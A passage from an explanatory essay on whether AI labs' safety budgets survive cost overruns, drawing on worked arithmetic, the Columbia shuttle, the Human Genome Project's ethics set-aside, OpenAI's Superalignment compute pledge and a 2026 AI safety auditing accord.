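Investors would have even less reason to check estimates if they expected taxpayers to cover the losses. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal guarantee, or "backstop", could help finance AI chips. She soon retracted this and said OpenAI was not seeking a guarantee. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because other labs would replace any that failed. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. But the company had recently asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers.

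A guarantee is valuable even if nobody uses it. If it lowered the interest rate on the example campus's $32 billion of debt from 7 to 5 percent, the owners would save $640 million a year, and taxpayers would take on the risk of a default. A tax credit also costs the public money, but lenders still have a reason to worry about default.

Sacks's argument is strongest if only one lab fails, since its data centers would still exist and competitors could rent them. It is weaker if demand for AI falls everywhere, because a large share of the debt depends on the same few tenants. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that AI investment accounted for nearly all US economic growth in the last quarter of 2025, so a government would be under pressure to prevent a collapse. He thinks it is too early to conclude that the industry endangers the financial system.

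Lenders don't seem to be counting on a rescue of the weaker companies. If they were, they would have little reason to demand concessions from CleanSpark or to lend CoreWeave less against one customer's contracts than another's.

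## Can a lab's promised safety budget survive a cost overrun?

A safety budget can survive a cost overrun if the lab has promised a definite amount that outsiders can check. If safety is planned as a tenth of a fixed budget but only gets what remains, an 8 percent overrun on everything else takes away 72 percent of its money. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to safety research, but the wording was too vague to determine how much it had to provide in any given year. People familiar with the work say the researchers got far less, though an overrun doesn't seem to have been the reason.

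### What a lab can promise

A safety budget is the money, staff or compute that a lab says it reserves for making its models safe. The simplest promise is a fixed sum, such as $100 million a year. A lab can instead promise a share of its spending, which rises and falls with its total budget, or a share of the compute it already holds, which is a fixed quantity of chips whatever the lab buys later. It can also promise to meet a condition, for example that it won't train its next model until the current one has passed certain tests. This doesn't set a budget, because the lab has to either spend whatever it takes to pass or wait.

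Suppose a lab has 100 units of money. It plans to spend 90 on capabilities, meaning more powerful models, and 10 on safety, but it has made no promise about either. Capabilities then cost 8 percent more than planned, and investors won't provide any more money:

capabilities = 90 × 1.08 = 97.2

left for safety = 100 − 97.2 = 2.8

If capabilities work runs 8 percent over budget and the safety budget absorbs the overrun, the safety budget falls by 72 percent, because the capabilities budget is nine times as large. An overrun of just over 11 percent would leave nothing for safety. Costs can rise by more than that, as when Oracle charged 20 percent more to renew expiring chip rentals in 2026.

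| What the lab promised | Safety budget if capabilities overrun by 8% and the total stays at 100 | Safety budget if the lab doubles its spending to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8 | Whatever remains |
| A fixed sum of 10 | 10 | 10, or 5% of spending |
| 10 percent of spending | 10 | 20, or 10% of spending |
| A tenth of the compute it held at the start | The same chips | The same chips, a smaller share |
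| Tests that a model must pass first | Whatever the tests cost | Whatever the tests cost |

In the second and third rows, the lab still has to absorb the overrun. It keeps its capabilities budget at 90 but gets about 7 percent less for it.

A fixed sum also buys less if the safety team needs the same chips that now cost more. After an 8 percent price rise, 10 units buy what 9.3 bought before. Promising safety a share of spending avoids this if the lab raises its budget to cover the overrun. To spend 97.2 units on capabilities and still give safety a tenth of the total, the lab needs 108 units. Safety then gets 10.8, which exactly covers the higher price.

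The bigger threat to a fixed safety budget is that the lab will buy more, and larger purchases are the main reason AI spending has grown. If total spending triples every year, a safety budget that starts at 10 percent of the total falls to about 1 percent after two years. The safety team can still do everything it originally planned, but it may have far larger models to examine.

A condition, such as requiring a model to pass safety tests before the company proceeds, avoids both problems, but it makes safety compete with the schedule. A company that has borrowed heavily owes interest for every month its data center sits idle waiting for a model to pass, so its managers have a strong reason to make the tests easier.

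### The space shuttle

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing 81.9 seconds after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the accident partly to a decade of tight budgets, during which the shuttle program lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power while NASA as a whole lost 13 percent.

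In 1994 the White House budget office insisted that NASA cover any overrun on the International Space Station from its budget for human space flight. The shuttle was the only other large program in that budget, so it stood to lose money if the station ran over, just as a lab's safety team does if it gets only what remains after other spending.

Transfers to the space station explain little of the shuttle's 40 percent budget cut. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA "repeatedly raided" the shuttle's budget to pay for the station's overruns, but the transfers it lists for fiscal 1997 to 2000 total only about $300 million, roughly 2.5 percent of the shuttle's funding in those years. Most of the steep cuts came in the early 1990s, when NASA had a flat budget and chose to keep all its major programs. The shuttle probably lost more money because NASA gave the station priority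 when it drew up each budget than because of later transfers.

The shuttle workforce fell by 42 percent, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. A smaller budget doesn't always make a program more dangerous. An outside review in 1994 found that the early cuts came mainly from greater efficiency and did not significantly affect the program. But by 2000 NASA had concluded that it had already cut too much. That year it also proposed safety upgrades to keep the shuttle flying until 2012 and beyond, then rejected or postponed nearly all of them.

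The station's overruns also put pressure on the shuttle's schedule. By 2001 the station was late and over budget, and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. NASA committed to launching an important section of the station on February 19, 2004. Delays accumulated but the date stayed the same, until NASA needed ten launches in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the Board believed the workforce.

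The shuttle program also paid for its own safety oversight. Its managers bought safety services from NASA's centers, so the program's budget determined how much oversight it got. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that headquarters fund the safety organization independently. It also wanted a separate engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. GAO had called for central funding of NASA's safety organizations in 1990, 13 years before the board's report.

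More money might not have saved *Columbia*. During the flight, managers refused their own engineers' request for images of the damage, which was a failure of judgment rather than funding. Under NASA's design rules, the fuel tank was also not supposed to shed foam, yet debris had struck the shuttle on every flight, and engineers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman had described the same habit, writing that under schedule pressure "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time". A lab that promises to meet a safety condition could fail in the same way even with its safety budget intact.

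### The genome project's ethics money

The Human Genome Project kept a promise to spend a percentage of its budget on studying the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. James Watson, its first director, announced at a press conference, in reply to a reporter's question, that the share would be 3 to 5 percent. Congress soon wrote a share into the project's funding law, at first 3 percent and later 5 percent. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues* confirms that the two agencies in charge spent 3 to 5 percent of their yearly genome budgets on this work, and describes the result as the world's largest bioethics program at the time.

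Those percentages of the $3.7 billion that the United States spent from 1990 to 2003 come to between $110 million and $185 million. Promising a share rather than a fixed sum made a large difference because annual funding rose fivefold. If Watson had promised the first year's dollar amount instead, the ethics program's yearly budget would have been about a fifth as large by the end.

The genome project's ethics budget is encouraging but weak evidence that a lab's safety budget would survive an overrun. The project roughly met its cost estimate, so nobody had to choose between funding sequencing and funding ethics. The ethicists also had no power to stop the sequencing. A safety team that can delay a lab's next model threatens the lab's revenue, which makes the team's budget a more tempting target for cuts.

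Critics have doubted how much the reserved money achieved. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) subtitled its chapter on the program "A Missed Opportunity?" Others have suspected the program was partly good public relations, since planners knew they would have to address these concerns to get billions of dollars from Congress. Dolan, Lee and Cho question whether science policy can serve the public interest when it is funded by a set-aside from the genome institute's own budget. Their concern is reasonable, because the researchers who studied the institute's effects on society depended on it for money, much as the shuttle's safety staff depended on the shuttle program.

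Reserving money also can't guarantee a result that depends on someone else. Researchers needed legislators to outlaw genetic discrimination, and Congress did not pass a general ban covering employers and health insurers until 2008, five years after the project ended. AI safety researchers have a similar problem if their managers are free to ignore what they find.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later it disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said the team never got close to 20 percent.

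OpenAI allocated compute every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between allocations. Kahn's sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

One of these sources also said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and tripled that every year, which is roughly how fast its spending on compute has grown recently.

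| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 percent every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1 percent for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0.5% |

Even on the most generous reading, the pledge gave safety 2 percent of the compute that OpenAI would have had over the whole period. It applied only to compute "secured to date" in July 2023, so its share of the total would have shrunk quickly even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full.

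The third reading would also have let OpenAI put off most of the compute until the fourth year. A 2026 New Yorker investigation found that the team received 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that means 1 to 2 percent of the 2023 compute, OpenAI could have said it was on schedule, and nobody could have disproved it before July 2027.

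The team's position also depended on Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who led it with Jan Leike. Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody influential enough to argue for its compute allocation. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage then got worse, while another said it had existed from the start.

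Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs. Fortune (2024) reported that eight more researchers, including the cofounder John Schulman, had left by August. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about future ones.

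The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. But Leike complained publicly about compute, so the account is probably broadly right. None of the sources blames a cost overrun. OpenAI had the chips and gave them to other work, which suggests the team would have done no better if compute had cost more than expected.

### What outsiders can see

An outsider usually can't calculate what share of its resources a lab spends on safety. System cards, the documents that labs publish with new models, describe how a model behaved in tests but not what the tests cost. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index mainly on their policies, practices and published research. American accounting rules require listed companies to report their total research spending, but not how much of it goes to safety.

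Companies have mostly promised governments that they will do certain safety work, not that they will spend a certain amount on it. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), AI companies committed to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The commitments to test particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market. The companies intended to keep all their commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. It is easy to check whether a company tested a model, but a week of testing by two people could satisfy the promise as well as a year of testing by a hundred. A lab short of money could therefore cut its testing without breaking its promise.

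In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers proposed in *Science* that large AI companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. For the lab in the example, that would mean about 33 units instead of 10, and an overrun in capabilities work would take a smaller share of the safety budget. If the lab planned to spend 67 units on capabilities and the work cost 8 percent more, safety would lose about 5 units, or 16 percent of its budget, compared with 72 percent when it had only 10 units.

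### Is spending the right thing to measure?

Labs can reply that the share of spending set aside for safety is a poor measure of safety, because much of the work that makes a model safe also makes it a better product. Training a model to follow instructions reduces the harm it does by accident, and customers pay for models that follow instructions. Testing a model before release finds dangerous behavior along with ordinary faults. Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike described safety work of this kind.

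Some research serves both safety and the product, so a lab's safety percentage depends on what counts as safety work. Suppose a lab spends 100 units on research, of which 5 go to a dedicated safety team, 30 to work that serves both purposes, and 65 to everything else. Its safety share is 5 percent, or 35 percent if the shared work counts. If a rule required a third, the lab could comply just by relabeling the shared work as safety research.

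Spending also doesn't measure how well people use the money. If researchers find a way to run the same tests at half the cost, the share of the lab's budget that goes to safety falls, but its models are no more dangerous. The first shuttle cuts seem to have been savings of this kind. The genome project's critics complained of the opposite problem, that the money arrived every year but did not achieve enough.

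These are good reasons not to rank labs by a single percentage, but weaker reasons for publishing nothing. Safety work that helps sell the current model will probably get funding anyway, because the lab would lose customers without it. An overrun most threatens research that won't pay off until much later models, such as the Superalignment team's, because a manager can postpone it without hurting any product. A lab could therefore report only the money and compute for safety research that its next product doesn't need. That figure would leave out a lot of useful work, but a sudden fall in it would be a warning that outsiders could act on.

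### What an auditor could check

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in which they agreed to let outsiders check part of their safety work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company is to have: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

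In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The board committees only "aim" to meet by then. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

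The auditors' task is to judge the company's controls rather than its budget. That may be more useful, because what matters is whether a control catches a dangerous model, however much was spent on it. But controls need staff and compute, and the company could cut both a few months after passing a one-time audit. Repeating the audit after any large budget cut would help.

Each company will also presumably pay its own auditor, as the shuttle program paid for its own safety staff, which creates a conflict of interest. Financial auditors have the same conflict, and American law reduces it by requiring an independent board committee, rather than the managers, to hire a listed company's auditor. The accord already asks for such a committee, so the six companies could easily copy this rule.

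An auditor could check a safety budget too, if the lab had promised something specific enough.

| Promise | What the auditor would check | How a lab could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | Payments for safety work | Count other work as safety |
| Share of spending | Payments for safety work and total spending | Count other work as safety |
| Share of compute already held | Hours of chip use, compared with holdings on a stated date | Postpone most of it |
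| Condition | Test results, and the date on which work resumed | Make the test easier |

OpenAI could have filled most of the gaps in its 2023 pledge by adding one sentence that stated how many chip-hours its safety team could use each quarter. It already allocated its compute every quarter, so it must have had the figures.

Conditions are the hardest promise to audit, because someone has to judge whether the test was good enough. They work best if the lab publishes the test and the passing score before it knows the result. In August 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had paused AI training for two weeks after a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lab can evidently stop training for a while. But a condition set beforehand protects better than a pause managers choose after an incident, because next time they may have more debt or a competitor closer behind and decide not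 to pause.

A lab could also decide in advance who pays for an overrun, as Meta did for construction in its Hyperion contract. It could commit to covering any overrun on chips or buildings from its capabilities budget, and have its auditor report any quarter in which it took the money from safety instead.
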